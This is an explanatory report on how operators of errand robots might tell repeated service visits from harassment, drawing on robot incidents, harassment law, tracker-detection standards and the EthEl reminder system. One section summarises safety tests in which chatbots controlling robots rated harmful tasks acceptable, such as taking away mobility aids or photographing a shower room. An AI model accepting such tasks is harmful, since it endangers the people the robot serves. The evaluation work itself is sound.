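# How a robot could tell repeated service from repeated harassment

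## Two kinds of repetition that can look alike

Some robots visit people at someone else's request. They carry parcels, pass on messages, check on a relative or remind a patient to take her tablets, and much of this work means returning to the same door many times. A person with a grudge can also send such a robot day after day to someone who wants to be left alone, and each visit may be short and polite. The problem is whether the robot, or the company that operates it, could tell these two kinds of repetition apart using what it can record. The harm at issue is harassment and irritation, short of physical injury.

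The *requester* is the person or organisation that tells the robot to make a visit. The *recipient* is the person the robot approaches, who may never have asked for the visit. A *series* is all the visits that one requester has the robot make to one recipient.

*Service repetition* is a series of visits that serves a legitimate purpose and would change or end if that purpose lapsed. For example, visits to remind someone to take their tablets stop when the course is finished. *Persecutory repetition* is a series of visits meant to distress, intimidate or wear down the recipient, though each visit may be harmless on its own.

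Some repetition fits neither definition. Suppose the clinic forgets to cancel the reminder visits, and they continue for a month after the last tablet. Nobody means any harm, so this isn't persecution, but the visits no longer have a purpose, so it isn't service either. The recipient may find it just as maddening as persecution.

What the requester intends, what the recipient suffers and what the robot can record are separate questions. A well-meaning requester can frighten someone badly, and a spiteful one can send a robot to a man who finds it funny. The robot can log times, doors, orders and replies, but not intention or distress. At best, its log contains *markers*, recordable things that are more common in one kind of repetition than in the other: whether the recipient benefits, has refused, is the only person approached, or gets more and more visits, and whether the visits follow his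 movements.

### One encounter, two readings

An incident in Macau shows how little an observer can conclude from a single encounter. On the evening of 5 March 2026, an elderly woman stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane to check her phone, and a humanoid robot stopped behind her. According to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*, she turned suddenly, its lights alarmed her, and she felt unwell and went to hospital. The robot had not touched her. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026), citing the Macau Post, quotes her as telling the robot, "You're making my heart race!"

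The woman, who was 70 according to Geo News (2026), thought that the robot, a Unitree G1, was following her. According to Audacy's *Police detain humanoid robot*, a representative of the education centre that owned the robot told a local broadcaster that it had stopped because she had, and was waiting for her to move so that it could get past.

News reports disagree on which of these accounts the police believed. Geo News attributes the waiting account to them. The Russian site Lenta.ru, retelling another outlet's story, reports that the police said the robot had followed her. The police statement that CBS News quotes supports neither account, since it says only that she "suddenly noticed a robot behind her".

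The three questions have different answers for this event. If the centre's account is true, nobody intended anything towards her. The operator said he was running a test. She was frightened all the same. A log of the robot's position would presumably show it coming up from behind, stopping close to her and staying there while she stood still, which is consistent with both following and waiting. The log might not show whether the operator or the program decided on the stop, because the robot was running on a mixture of programmed movement and remote control. A longer record could distinguish following from waiting, for example if the robot had taken the same three turnings as she did or had stood behind her again the next evening. Nobody reported anything of the kind. She pressed no charges, and the police reminded the operator to take more care.

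Seven months later, on the night of 10 to 11 October 2026, a robot in Cologne touched the buttocks of a 16-year-old girl and made thrusting movements towards her, according to police. Its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion allegedly filmed and streamed the scene, the Associated Press reported in *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (ABC News, 2026). Two days later, neither had been charged, and investigators were still examining whether the movements were preprogrammed or someone was controlling them live. If the police account is accurate, the robot's behaviour was wrong even if it happened only once.

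In the Cologne case, the robot's history helps show whether the incident was an accident, though it isn't what makes the touching wrong. The owner says the robot bumped into the girl by chance while dodging a passer-by. But Freund, in *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige*, notes that videos of earlier outings show it making obscene thrusting movements in front of young women, and quotes an automation engineer, Ralf Beck, who thinks such a robot would normally need somebody to trigger a movement like that. Koebler (2026), in *There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot*, describes at least a few weeks of livestreamed pranks with the same machine, most of them "annoying but not illegal". This history makes an accident harder to believe, at least where the thrusting is concerned.

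Those weeks of pranks are also not a series in the sense defined above, because they targeted whoever happened to be in the street. A robot should refuse acts like the one in Cologne outright, without counting how often they have happened. It should count acts like knocking on a door, which no sensible rule would forbid but which may become wrong when repeated.

### What harassment law asks

Harassment law already deals with wrongs that build up through repetition. Section 1 of the UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids a person to pursue a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another and that he "knows or ought to know" does so. Under section 7, harassing someone includes alarming them or causing them distress, and where there is one victim, a course of conduct requires conduct on at least two occasions. This is only a minimum, so knocking twice is not harassment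 merely because it happened twice.

A person "ought to know" that his conduct is harassment if "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think so, whether or not he was malicious. In *Regina v Colohan*, decided in 2001, a man convicted of harassment argued that the court should relax this test because he had schizophrenia. The Court of Appeal refused because the reasonable person does not take on the defendant's characteristics. Mental Health Law Online's *Loake v CPS* (2017) reports a later ruling that a defendant can still plead insanity, because criminal liability depends on more than what a reasonable person would think.

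So a series of contacts can be harassment even if nobody has proved that the sender wished to hurt anyone, and even if the sender had a good reason to make contact. In Roberts v Bank of Scotland, which Housing Rights' *Customer awarded damages for harassment by their bank* summarises, a customer had exceeded her overdraft. The bank's own log recorded 547 calls or attempted calls to her between December 2007 and January 2009, or nine to ten a week. The Court of Appeal accepted that she was in breach of contract and that the bank was entitled to contact her about it. But it held that the debt gave the bank no right to "bombard the debtor with endless and repeated telephone calls", and it upheld damages of £7,500, though she still had to pay what she owed. The bank had a legitimate purpose, recovering its money, so its calls were harassment that doesn't fit the definition of persecutory repetition.

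The Act's defences can cover ordinary services. A person can defend a course of conduct by showing that it was meant to prevent or detect crime, that the law required it, or that it was reasonable in the circumstances. A clinic whose reminders upset a patient would probably rely on the last defence, though a court might not consider the reminders harassment at all.

Using a robot makes it harder to say whose conduct is at issue. The Act refers to persons, and a court would most likely treat a robot as it treats a telephone, as the means by which somebody acts. Where an operator's staff stand between the requester and the door, section 7 seems to apply. Under that section, if one person procures another's conduct, it is treated as the procurer's conduct too, and a court judges the procurer's knowledge and purpose by what he contemplated or could reasonably have foreseen when he procured it.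 The requester therefore can't avoid responsibility just because a company sent the robot. The company may also be liable, because the test depends on the information a person has, and the company's log may contain the words "do not come again".

One part of section 1 requires a particular purpose. The Act also covers harassment of two or more people, and one occasion for each person is enough if the harasser intends to persuade someone to give up something he is entitled to do, or to do something he is under no obligation to do. A landlord who sent a robot once to each of several tenants to frighten them out of their flats might fall under it, even though no single tenant experienced any repetition.

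### Whether purpose or effect makes the wrong

Behind the statute is a disagreement about what is wrong with a campaign of harmless visits in the first place.

One answer is that purpose separates service from harassment. A knock and a polite question are the same event whoever ordered them, but thirty of them become persecution if somebody means them to hurt. This explains why few people would blame a clinic for upsetting a patient who hates to think about her illness. It also means that approaching someone who is easily frightened isn't wrong just because it frightens her. If effect alone decided the matter, a robot waiting for a lane to clear in Macau would have been used to wrong a woman simply because she turned round and was frightened.

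But others can't see a person's purpose directly, and people tend to judge their own purposes generously. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), a man had fallen out with his former employer and begun writing to the police and other authorities to accuse him of fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports that the allegations had no factual basis and that he persisted with them. The trial judge found that this was harassment but accepted his defence because he sincerely believed he was investigating crime. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the Court of Appeal disagreed, partly on the ground that only the purpose of the conduct counted, not the man's own purpose. The Supreme Court also ruled against him, by four to one. *Case Law, Hayes v Willoughby, harassment defence requires rational belief* (McColgan, 2013) explains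 that, under the ruling, sincere belief is not enough for the defence, which requires a rational belief that the conduct serves to prevent or detect crime. A former friend who is convinced that his daily visits are for the recipient's own good is in much the same position, morally if not legally.

The other answer is the effect. Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar whom Freund interviewed about Cologne, said that it makes hardly any difference to the person touched whether a hand, a stick or a robot did it. She was talking about a single touch and the instrument used, but the point extends fairly naturally to intentions. A man who hears a knock at his door every evening is still disturbed after he learns that the sender meant well. The bank's customer was in that position, and the court sided with her.

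The extension isn't perfect, because how much people suffer depends partly on what they think the purpose is. Fourteen reminders from a clinic affect a person differently from fourteen identically worded ones from an enemy. The lights alone may have frightened the woman in Macau, but believing that something was following her probably made it worse.

English law takes a position in between, where the effect counts only as far as a reasonable person with the same information would have seen it. Under section 8 of the same Act, which covers Scotland, the course of conduct must amount to harassment, and it must either be intended as harassment or occur in circumstances where it would appear so to a reasonable person.

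It is sensible for a robot to consider both the purpose of repeated visits and their effect on the recipient, but for different decisions. Purpose separates harassment from a service that annoys people, so the markers need to provide evidence of purpose. But an operator can stop visits that are plainly making someone miserable without first deciding that the requester meant harm.

### An invented building

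This example and its numbers are invented. An errand robot serves a building of 40 flats between 07:00 and 23:00. On every visit, it knocks, speaks one sentence, waits a short while and leaves.

A clinic has ordered 14 medication reminders a week, for four weeks, for a woman in flat 12. She sends the robot away four times but never asks for the service to end. Each time is a *refusal*, meaning that the recipient turns away one visit.

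A man lives in flat 30, and his former flatmate has ordered the robot to visit him and "ask if he needs anything". At the end of the second week, the man tells the robot "do not come again". This is a *withdrawal of consent*, a request that the whole series end, though the term fits imperfectly because he never asked for the visits. The visits continue. In this example, the former flatmate wants to wear him down, but the robot has no access to this fact.

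| Week | Flat 12, visits ordered by the clinic | Flat 30, visits ordered by the former flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 56 | 32 |

Counting visits would point the robot to the wrong case, because the woman receiving a service has 56 visits and the man being persecuted has 32. Any limit on the total that is low enough to flag the flatmate will flag the clinic first. Weekly counts are hardly better. The flatmate overtakes the clinic only in the fourth week, by a single visit, and by then the robot has knocked at flat 30 another 24 times since the man told it to stay away. A limit borrowed from the courts would not help either, because the clinic's 14 visits a week are well above the rate at which the Bank of Scotland was telephoning its customer.

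## Keeping a record that can show a pattern

In the fourth week, the robot receives 15 orders to visit the man in flat 30, all worded the same as the first: "Go to flat 30 and ask if he needs anything." If the robot looks only at the order when deciding whether to obey, it must treat identical orders identically, so it will make either all 32 visits or none. If it makes none, it must also refuse a neighbour who sends it once with the same question after the man has had an operation. Better judgement of single orders won't help, because the last order differs from the first only in the 31 visits that came before it. The decision has to depend on both the order and the history, so somebody has to keep a history.

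### What robot safety tests examine

Many newer robots use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to turn ordinary speech into actions. Researchers usually test these robots by giving the model a dangerous instruction and checking whether it refuses.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that a language model was controlling a robot that had arms and could talk to people, and asked the chatbot to rate a list of tasks. One version of the prompt asked only how difficult each task was, while the other also asked whether it was acceptable.

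Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful. Of these, HuggingChat rated ten acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one, and all four accepted taking mobility aids from their users. The researchers judged a model unsafe if it failed even once, so all four failed. They also counted it as a failure when a model called a harmful task feasible, reasoning that a robot can refuse a task by calling it impossible. That seems too strict, since blackmail is wrong but feasible. The scores matter less here than the design of the test, because the models are long out of date and the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once on each model.

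Two of the tasks bear on repetition. One was to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, which ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted even though they rejected a task described as "sexual predation". The repetition is part of the instruction, so a model can judge it from that sentence alone. The other was a practical joke, rearranging the keys on someone's keyboard. The researchers listed it as acceptable but noted that such jokes could amount to harassment depending on their duration, severity and frequency. The chatbots could not take frequency into account because the prompt described the joke once, with no history, and specified that the model would have no access to databases.

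Later benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are much larger, but most have the same design. *SayDo* (2026) reports that the largest group of safety benchmarks for robots places the hazard in the instruction. For example, *AGENTSAFE* (2025) contains 8,100 hazardous instructions, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has 3,403 scenarios with explicitly dangerous instructions.

Some benchmarks do test more than a single step. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks, some of which have risky steps inside longer plans. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses those longer tasks to check whether a safeguard catches hazards that depend on the sequence of steps. *CAPSafe* (2026) has models plan household tasks around several hazards at once, and finds that a model can recognise dangerous actions well and still make unsafe plans.

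These tests come closest to what is needed because the danger develops over time. But it develops within one task, probably over minutes or hours, and the hazards are household accidents. None of the descriptions mentions a test in which a robot receives weeks of individually harmless orders about the same person and has to notice the pattern. Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. A researcher could give a model the two series from the invented building and score it on whether it questions the flatmate's visits and lets the clinic's continue.

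### What to write down at each visit

A usable record needs seven fields for every visit, and each of the markers in this report depends on at least one of them.

| Field | What to write down | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The account that placed the order, and who is behind it if the operator knows | Nobody can sort visits into series, so every count mixes the clinic's visits with other people's |
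| Recipient | The door, and any name given in the order | Nobody can check whether one person is singled out |
| Stated purpose | The requester's own words, and an end date if there is one | Nobody can check whether the visits benefit the recipient, or find others approached for the same reason |
| Time | When the order arrived and when the robot knocked | Nobody can measure frequency or increase, or compare the visits with the recipient's movements |
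| Outcome | Accepted, sent away, no answer, or abandoned | Refusals disappear |
| Recipient's words | The sentence spoken to the robot, as spoken | A refusal looks the same as a withdrawal of consent |
| Who set the schedule | The requester, the recipient, the operator's staff or its software | Nobody can tell whose choice the timing reflects |

If the log has no times, it shows only that flat 30 had 32 visits. The total would be the same for eight visits a week over four weeks as for the actual weekly counts of 3, 5, 9 and 15.

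The log should record the recipient's exact words. If it contains only outcomes, "not now" and "do not come again" both become "sent away". The woman in flat 12, with four refusals, might then seem the less willing of the two recipients, although she never asked for the service to end. A person can also reread an exact sentence later, whereas if software at the door records only a category and chooses the wrong one, the mistake may be impossible to correct. Recording speech creates a privacy risk, because a microphone at an open door also picks up whoever is talking inside, so the robot should keep only the sentence addressed to it.

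The log should also include unanswered knocks, since a knock can disturb someone who doesn't come to the door. The Bank of Scotland's log included attempted calls too.

The easiest field to forget is the one that records who set the schedule. Without it, the timing of visits is as hard to interpret as the robot's stop in Macau. If the robot knocks at an awkward hour, the former flatmate may have chosen that time, or software may have postponed the visit because the lift was busy.

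The stated purpose is worth recording because it gives the operator something definite to check, such as whether the four-week course of tablets has finished. It may be false, because a spiteful requester can write "wellbeing check" as easily as a clinic can.

### How phones detect unwanted trackers

Phone makers already run a system that detects repeated presence. People attach small tracking tags to keys and luggage. The tags broadcast a Bluetooth signal, and passing phones report where they received it so the owner can find a lost item. Someone can also hide a tag in another person's bag and use the network to follow that person.

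To counter this, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), a specification by Apple and Google engineers, sets out how a tag should behave so that a stranger's phone can notice it. After more than 30 minutes away from its owner's phone, the tag switches to "separated" mode and broadcasts a signal that other phones can recognise as a tracker's. It then keeps the same random address for 24 hours, instead of changing it every 15 minutes as it does near its owner. This lets a phone recognise at work the same tag it detected at breakfast, and the phone alerts its user if an unknown tag seems to be travelling with them.

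People who may not have a suitable phone get a separate warning. After a random 8 to 24 hours in separated mode, a tag with a motion detector starts checking whether it is moving, and makes a sound if it is. After ten sounds or 20 seconds of movement, it goes silent for six hours, then starts again.

The phone's software decides how long a tag must travel with someone before the phone raises an alert. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set out to define a baseline algorithm for this decision. IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult) Internet Drafts* gives July 2025 as the target date for submitting the protocol. But in the August 2026 draft *DULT Threat Model*, Delano, Lowell and Prabhu (2026) still describe the protocol as under development and the document on algorithms as still to come.

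Harmless tags can set off these alerts. If a woman borrows her sister's car, her phone may detect the tag on her sister's keys travelling with her all day. Delano and colleagues say that companions and public transport can cause false alerts, and warn that people who get too many may stop taking them seriously. Possible remedies are to let users choose how sensitive the alerts are and to let them silence tags they know to be safe. *AirGuard* (2022) introduced an app, designed to protect Android users from stalking with Apple's trackers, that offers three sensitivity levels.

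The specification also prevents many false alerts by suppressing them while a tag is near its owner, so a passenger carrying tagged keys doesn't set off alerts for other passengers. But the same rule hides some of the worst cases. Delano and colleagues describe a scenario, composed from reports in the field, in which a jealous partner hides a tag in the car of the person they live with. Because the two share a home, the tag spends most of its time near its owner and causes no alerts there. A robot operator would create a similar gap if it ignored every visit ordered by someone in the recipient's household. That rule would exempt a husband who uses the robot to check on his wife as well as one who uses it to send her reminders.

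The system does this without telling the phone's user who owns the tag. The company running the network keeps the owner's verified contact details, but someone who finds the tag can see only a fragment, such as the last four digits of a phone number. Delano and colleagues propose showing no more than two. To retrieve the fragment over Bluetooth, the finder has to physically handle the tag, such as by holding down a button. People can often recognise a relative's number from the fragment, but they can't use it to look up a stranger. Police can request the full details, which the company should keep for at least 25 days after the owner gives up the tag and then delete.

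An operator could likewise recognise people without naming them. To count repeat visits, it needs to know when the same requester sends the robot to the same door, but it doesn't need the name of the requester or the person visited. It could replace each name with a permanent code, have software count the visits between each pair of codes, and store the list matching codes to names separately, for staff to open when a count looks worrying.

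The comparison has limits. The specification is compulsory only for small items that are hard to find. It is recommended for anything longer than 30 cm, which would include most robots that knock on doors. The man in flat 30 can already tell when a robot is outside, but he needs a record that makes other people believe him about how often it comes. A phone user can dismiss an alert because she knows the keys are her sister's, but the operator's staff have never met anyone in the building.

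### Counting people or addresses

Counting by address is simple because the robot already needs the address to make the visit, but the record becomes wrong when people move. If the man leaves flat 30 for flat 8, his count restarts at zero, and the next tenant of flat 30 is recorded as having said "do not come again" when she never did. Counting by address also combines the visits to everyone who shares a flat.

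That merging is sometimes useful. In another scenario from Delano and colleagues, an abusive parent puts a tag on a child to find out where the other parent now lives. A requester could likewise send a robot to ask for the child every evening, when the real target is the adult who opens the door. A count by person would list those visits under the child, but a count by address would include them with the other visits to the home.

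A robot that counts by person can continue the same count when the recipient moves to a new flat, or when it meets them in the lobby or the street, as long as it can recognise them. It could recognise them by their face, their account with the operator, or the name in the order.

Face recognition works even if the recipient has no phone and says nothing. But to find one face, the robot has to scan everyone who passes it, which produces a log of where people were and when. That log would be very useful to a harasser. Face recognition may also work less well for some people. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the software that robots use to detect people more often missed children, women and people with darker skin. Those audits tested detection, not recognition, but a robot can't count its visits to someone it fails to detect.

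EU law makes face recognition even harder to justify. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation places biometric data used to identify a person in a special category, which a company may process only under a few exceptions, such as explicit consent. The woman in flat 12 could agree to a face check before the robot hands over anything. Consent would be harder to get from the man in flat 30, who never asked for the visits, and from the neighbours the robot passes on the stairs. The EU's AI Act bans real-time biometric identification in public places only for law enforcement, so that ban wouldn't stop an errand company. But the Act also lists remote biometric identification in general as high-risk, which brings extra duties once those rules apply. That category doesn't include checks that only confirm someone is who she claims to be.

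Accounts avoid scanning strangers, because people choose to open them. They suit patients who signed up for a service, but they work poorly for the man in flat 30, who would have to give his details to the company that keeps knocking in order to be left alone. For home visits, the address and the name in the order are probably enough, with an optional code that recipients can use to keep their withdrawal of consent in force at a new address. This would miss some encounters in lobbies and streets, but the robot wouldn't have to identify everyone it meets.

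### How long to keep the record, and who holds it

A log that keeps only seven days would fail in the invented building. At the end of the fourth week, it would show 15 visits to flat 30, but not that there used to be three. The man said "do not come again" at the end of the second week, so that entry would expire at the end of the third, after nine more visits, and the last 15 would happen with no objection on record. A 14-day log would show the rise from nine to 15, but it too would have lost his request by the end of the fourth week.

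Real harassment campaigns can last much longer than a month, as the Bank of Scotland's calls did. But a year's record of visits to flat 12 would reveal when the woman takes her medicine, when she is usually at home and when she was too ill to answer. The EU's data protection rules also forbid companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a company can't keep such a record just because it might be useful one day.

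The operator can keep different fields for different lengths of time. It could keep full entries for four or five weeks and weekly totals for a year, so that the first month at flat 30 is reduced to four totals. A withdrawal of consent should stay on record until the recipient cancels it, because deleting it allows the visits to start again. If a recipient complains, the operator should stop deleting any entries in that series, since the recipient may need them in court.

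Keeping the log inside one robot exposes the least data, and the robot can read it without a network connection. But if the company sends a different robot next time, that robot starts with an empty log. A log shared across the whole fleet seems the sensible minimum, because it avoids this problem with little further loss of privacy, as the company already holds the orders.

Sharing logs across companies would catch a requester who switches to a competitor after one company cuts him off. It would also create a citywide list of who sends robots to whom, and anyone who broke into it could find a person who had moved to escape them. Using codes in place of names would help less here than inside one company, because all the companies would have to turn addresses into codes in the same way to match their records. A city has few enough addresses that someone who knew the method and its secret key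 could try them all.

The tracker system instead relies on a shared signal format, and each person's own phone detects the trackers. Apple, Google, Samsung and Amazon all have entries in Ledvina and colleagues' temporary registry of tracking networks. Similarly, robots could send a signed receipt to the recipient's phone at every visit, with the time, the company and a code for the requester. The recipient would then have a single history covering several companies, without any of them seeing the others' data. Delano and colleagues recommend a comparable log for tracker alerts, which would store the account, device, location and time of each alert in a form that is hard to edit.

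But a phone is not always a safe place for such a log. Delano and colleagues cite a 2018 study of how partners misuse technology, in which 72% of survivors said an abuser had forced or pressured them to share passwords, and 41% said an abuser living with them had gone through their device. They suggest someone in that position might want to read the alerts from another phone or computer. The man in flat 30 might be better off asking the operator for a printed copy if the former flatmate still knows his passwords.

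## Checking whether the person approached benefits

The clinic's visits help the woman in flat 12 take her tablets, while the former flatmate's visits annoy the man in flat 30 and do little else for him. Whether the recipient benefits therefore seems a natural test for any series, but "benefit" can mean at least four things, and an operator needs different evidence for each.

### Four things benefit can mean

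The recipient may accept what the robot brings, or she may have asked for the visit. The visit may serve her interests even though she would rather not have it, as with unpleasant medicine. Or it may serve someone else's legitimate interest, as when a robot delivers court papers, inspects a boiler or checks a fire door for a security firm.

| Meaning of benefit | What to record | Innocent visits it wrongly flags | Harmful visits it misses |
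|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient accepts what the robot brings | The outcome of every visit | Medicine that a confused patient turns away | Parcels that a frightened man takes so that the robot will leave |
| The recipient asked for the visit | A request from her own account, or a form she signed | A surprise birthday cake | Visits that someone else ordered in her name |
| The visit serves her interests, welcome or not | Who confirms the need, and when it ends | A neighbour's offer of help, which no professional has certified | A controlling relative who can point to a real prescription |
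| The visit serves someone else's legitimate interest | The authority for it, and the event that completes it | An inspection whose reference number the office left out | A landlord who inspects the same flat every week |

An operator can use these records to calculate what share of the visits had a confirmed reason on the day the robot made them. The reason could be the recipient's own request, a need supported by a prescription or similar document, or legal authority for a task that is not yet complete. Court papers, for example, are no longer a reason to visit once the person has received them.

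For flat 12, the share is 56 visits out of 56, provided the clinic can produce the prescription. If the clinic forgets to cancel the reminders and they run for another four weeks, the share falls to 56 out of 112, low enough for the operator to see that something has gone wrong.

This calculation leaves out acceptance, although it is the easiest of the four to record. People turn down things that would do them good, sometimes because the offer is generous.

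### Turning down a free gift

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested this at a university in New Zealand. A young man or a small humanoid robot, Nao, called out to passers-by, told them that some cookies were left over from a meal with friends, and offered them one. In half of the conditions, the man or the robot also offered them two dollars to eat it. A researcher controlled the robot from a nearby table, and the passers-by did not know they were in a study.

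People were less likely to accept the cookie when it came with money. Of those who answered the man, 65% accepted the cookie alone but only 24% accepted it with two dollars. For the robot, the published regression coefficients imply acceptance rates of about 61% and 30%. When the researchers asked people to explain their choice, 28 of the 60 the robot had offered money mentioned some suspicion, compared with seven of the 56 it had offered only a cookie. Some said that robots don't eat or have friends, so a person must be behind the offer, and they did not trust that person.

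These percentages leave out everyone who noticed the robot and kept walking. There were 388 of them, compared with 17 for the man, and a few made detours of more than ten metres. If all 388 count as refusals, the robot's acceptance rate over both offers drops from about 45% to about 10%. An operator that measures acceptance therefore has to decide beforehand whether walking past counts as a refusal, because that decision can affect the measured rate more than what the robot brings.

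This experiment involved cookies rather than medicine, nearly all the participants were students, and nobody received a second visit. A patient who knows her clinic would presumably be less suspicious. Still, people responded worse to the better offer, so a low acceptance rate is poor evidence that visits do no good.

A fuller explanation at the door might help. In an online version with 466 Americans, people who thought the robot had explained itself well also tended to think it meant well (a correlation of 0.54). This doesn't prove that the explanation produced the trust, but a robot can easily say who sent it and why.

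### EthEl, a reminder system that weighs refusals

If a patient refuses something she needs, somebody has to weigh the refusal against the need. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe EthEl, a prototype that does this for medication. It determines when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to tell an overseer, probably her doctor, that she hasn't.

The overseer first enters the time the dose is due. He then enters the greatest harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop. Finally, he enters the greatest good the dose could do and how many hours it would take for that good to be lost.

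EthEl scores each possible action on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2, a serious violation of the duty, to +2, full satisfaction. While the patient goes without her dose, the program raises the scores for reminding her on the first two duties and lowers those for leaving her alone. If she ignores a reminder, it likewise raises the scores for notifying the overseer and lowers those for not notifying him. It then subtracts one action's scores from the other's, duty by duty, and checks whether the differences satisfy a rule.

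The Andersons used a learning program to find that rule. They took a dilemma familiar to health workers, in which a patient rejects a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties and this scale gave 18 possible cases. The Andersons trained the program on four cases on which ethicists agreed, along with the same four reversed as examples of the wrong answer. The rule it found gave the right answer in the remaining 14.

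Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it intentionally and with enough understanding, free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear. EthEl applies the same rule to its own choices, but it notifies the overseer where a health worker would try again.

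The numbers in this example are illustrative, not the Andersons' own. Suppose the harm from a missed dose rises evenly over four hours to a score of 2, meaning considerable harm, and the patient's failure to take the dose isn't fully autonomous. After two hours, leaving her alone violates the duty to avoid harm by one point, which counts as "any" harm, so EthEl reminds her. If the tablet would only make her feel better, and that benefit took the same four hours to disappear, EthEl would wait until nearly all of it had gone. If she refuses and too little is at stake for the rule to apply, EthEl accepts the refusal for now and does not notify anyone.

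Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, explain the scores a little differently. In their example, the patient is an hour late but in no danger. They list each action's scores in the order harm, good, autonomy. A reminder scores (0, 0, −1) and staying quiet scores (0, 0, 2). The totals are −1 and 2, so EthEl stays quiet. Later, a reminder scores (1, 1, −1) and then (2, 2, −1), and EthEl speaks.

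Adding is easier to follow than the Andersons' method, but the two can give different answers. A large enough benefit outweighs any refusal in a sum, whereas the Andersons' rule, taken literally, forbids challenging a fully autonomous refusal however much good the medicine would do.

That protection depends on knowing whether a refusal is fully autonomous, but none of the inputs the Andersons list measures this. The overseer describes the medicine, not the patient's state of mind. A patient may say "no, thank you" to the robot because she has thought hard about side effects or because she is confused.

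Repetition is an even bigger gap. In Lucas and Comstock's example, each reminder lowers the patient's autonomy score by one point, however many reminders came before. They imagine EthEl reminding her every five minutes for two hours. The last of those 24 reminders would carry the same penalty as the first, though most people would find it considerably more irritating. A benefit test for repeated visits needs a penalty that grows as the visits accumulate. Otherwise each visit, judged separately, will be justified for as long as the need lasts.

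The Andersons later extended the approach to a robot with more duties and more possible actions. A sample table in slides hosted by Internet2 (2017) gives an autonomy score of 0 for reminding a patient, −1 for warning her and −2 for notifying someone. Telling a third person therefore counts as more intrusive than speaking to her again. The robot's inputs listed in the slides include "refused medication" and "ignored warning", but not a count of earlier refusals. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report implementing the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

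Commercial reminder systems can be much simpler. According to *Medication Reminders*, a page in GrandCare's manual, carers can set a rule that alerts them when the patient doesn't report having taken a dose. The reminder also disappears when the period for that dose ends, which is a sensible feature for a robot to copy. But the system records only what the patient reports. She may have taken the tablet and ignored the screen, or pressed the button without taking it.

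### Useful things from an unwelcome sender

EthEl relies on an honest overseer. A spiteful overseer could enter "considerable harm" for a vitamin pill and use the system to pester someone.

The case is harder when the benefit is real. Suppose the former flatmate hears that the man in flat 30 has flu and sends the robot with soup and bread. The man is hungry and takes them. He is better fed, and the log records a useful delivery that he accepted, but he has also learned that the flatmate knows he is ill and can reach his door at any time.

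To find out whether the man objects to the soup or to its sender, the robot could name the sender before handing anything over and record his answer. It could also offer to bring the same groceries on his own account. These checks could show the operator that he wants the food but not from the flatmate, which an acceptance rate would not reveal.

The robot will learn less by asking the sender. In the second edition of *Stalkers and Their Victims*, Mullen, Pathé and Purcell describe Patrick, who kept telephoning and approaching his estranged wife although a court had forbidden it. He considered these reasonable attempts at reconciliation and thought the calls showed how important she was to him. She barricaded herself in her house and feared for her life and her child's. Patrick seems to have believed what he said, so if a form had asked him the purpose of each contact, his answers would have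 been honest but would not have helped anyone protect her.

The same book lists ordering goods on the victim's behalf among the activities associated with stalking, although it isn't part of the core definition. The test of whether the recipient asked for the visit fails badly here, because the order is in her name and looks like her own. The goods may be fine, like the pizzas that American judges received at home without ordering them. The operator can reduce the problem by confirming unusual orders through contact details that the recipient gave it herself, since the sender can supply a false telephone number with the order. Once she says she didn't place an order, staff should hold any others in her name until she confirms them.

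Section 238 of the German Criminal Code, in the English text published by Bochum Police, specifically covers a person who misuses someone else's personal data to order goods or services for that person, or to get third parties to contact them. It also covers attempts to make contact "via third parties", so a stalker who gets a robot company to visit his victim's door might fall under it even if he orders in his own name.

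That English text seems to be the older version, which required persistent conduct likely to seriously impair the victim's way of life. Since October 2021, the German text has required repeated conduct likely to impair it more than insignificantly. Both versions include the clause about orders and require the conduct to be unauthorised, so a son who orders his mother's shopping with her permission does not commit the offence.

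### Visits with no legitimate purpose

Some laws make purpose part of the offense. Under section 240.26 of New York's Penal Law, a person commits harassment in the second degree if he intends to harass, annoy or alarm someone and repeatedly does things that alarm or seriously annoy that person and "serve no legitimate purpose". In *People v Stuart* (2003), New York's highest court interpreted similar words in the state's stalking law to mean that the person had no reason or excuse for engaging the other except to hound, frighten, intimidate or threaten them.

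An operator could adopt this test, but a requester can pass it too easily. Almost any visit has a respectable-sounding reason, and the flatmate's order already contains one. The Bank of Scotland would probably have passed it too, since its customer did owe it money.

Germany's Violence Protection Act, under which courts issue protection orders, starts instead with the recipient's objection. EIGE, the EU's institute for gender equality, summarises it as applying to someone who repeatedly stalks a person "against that person's expressly stated wishes". The sender's reasons matter only after that, through an exception for conduct that pursues legitimate interests.

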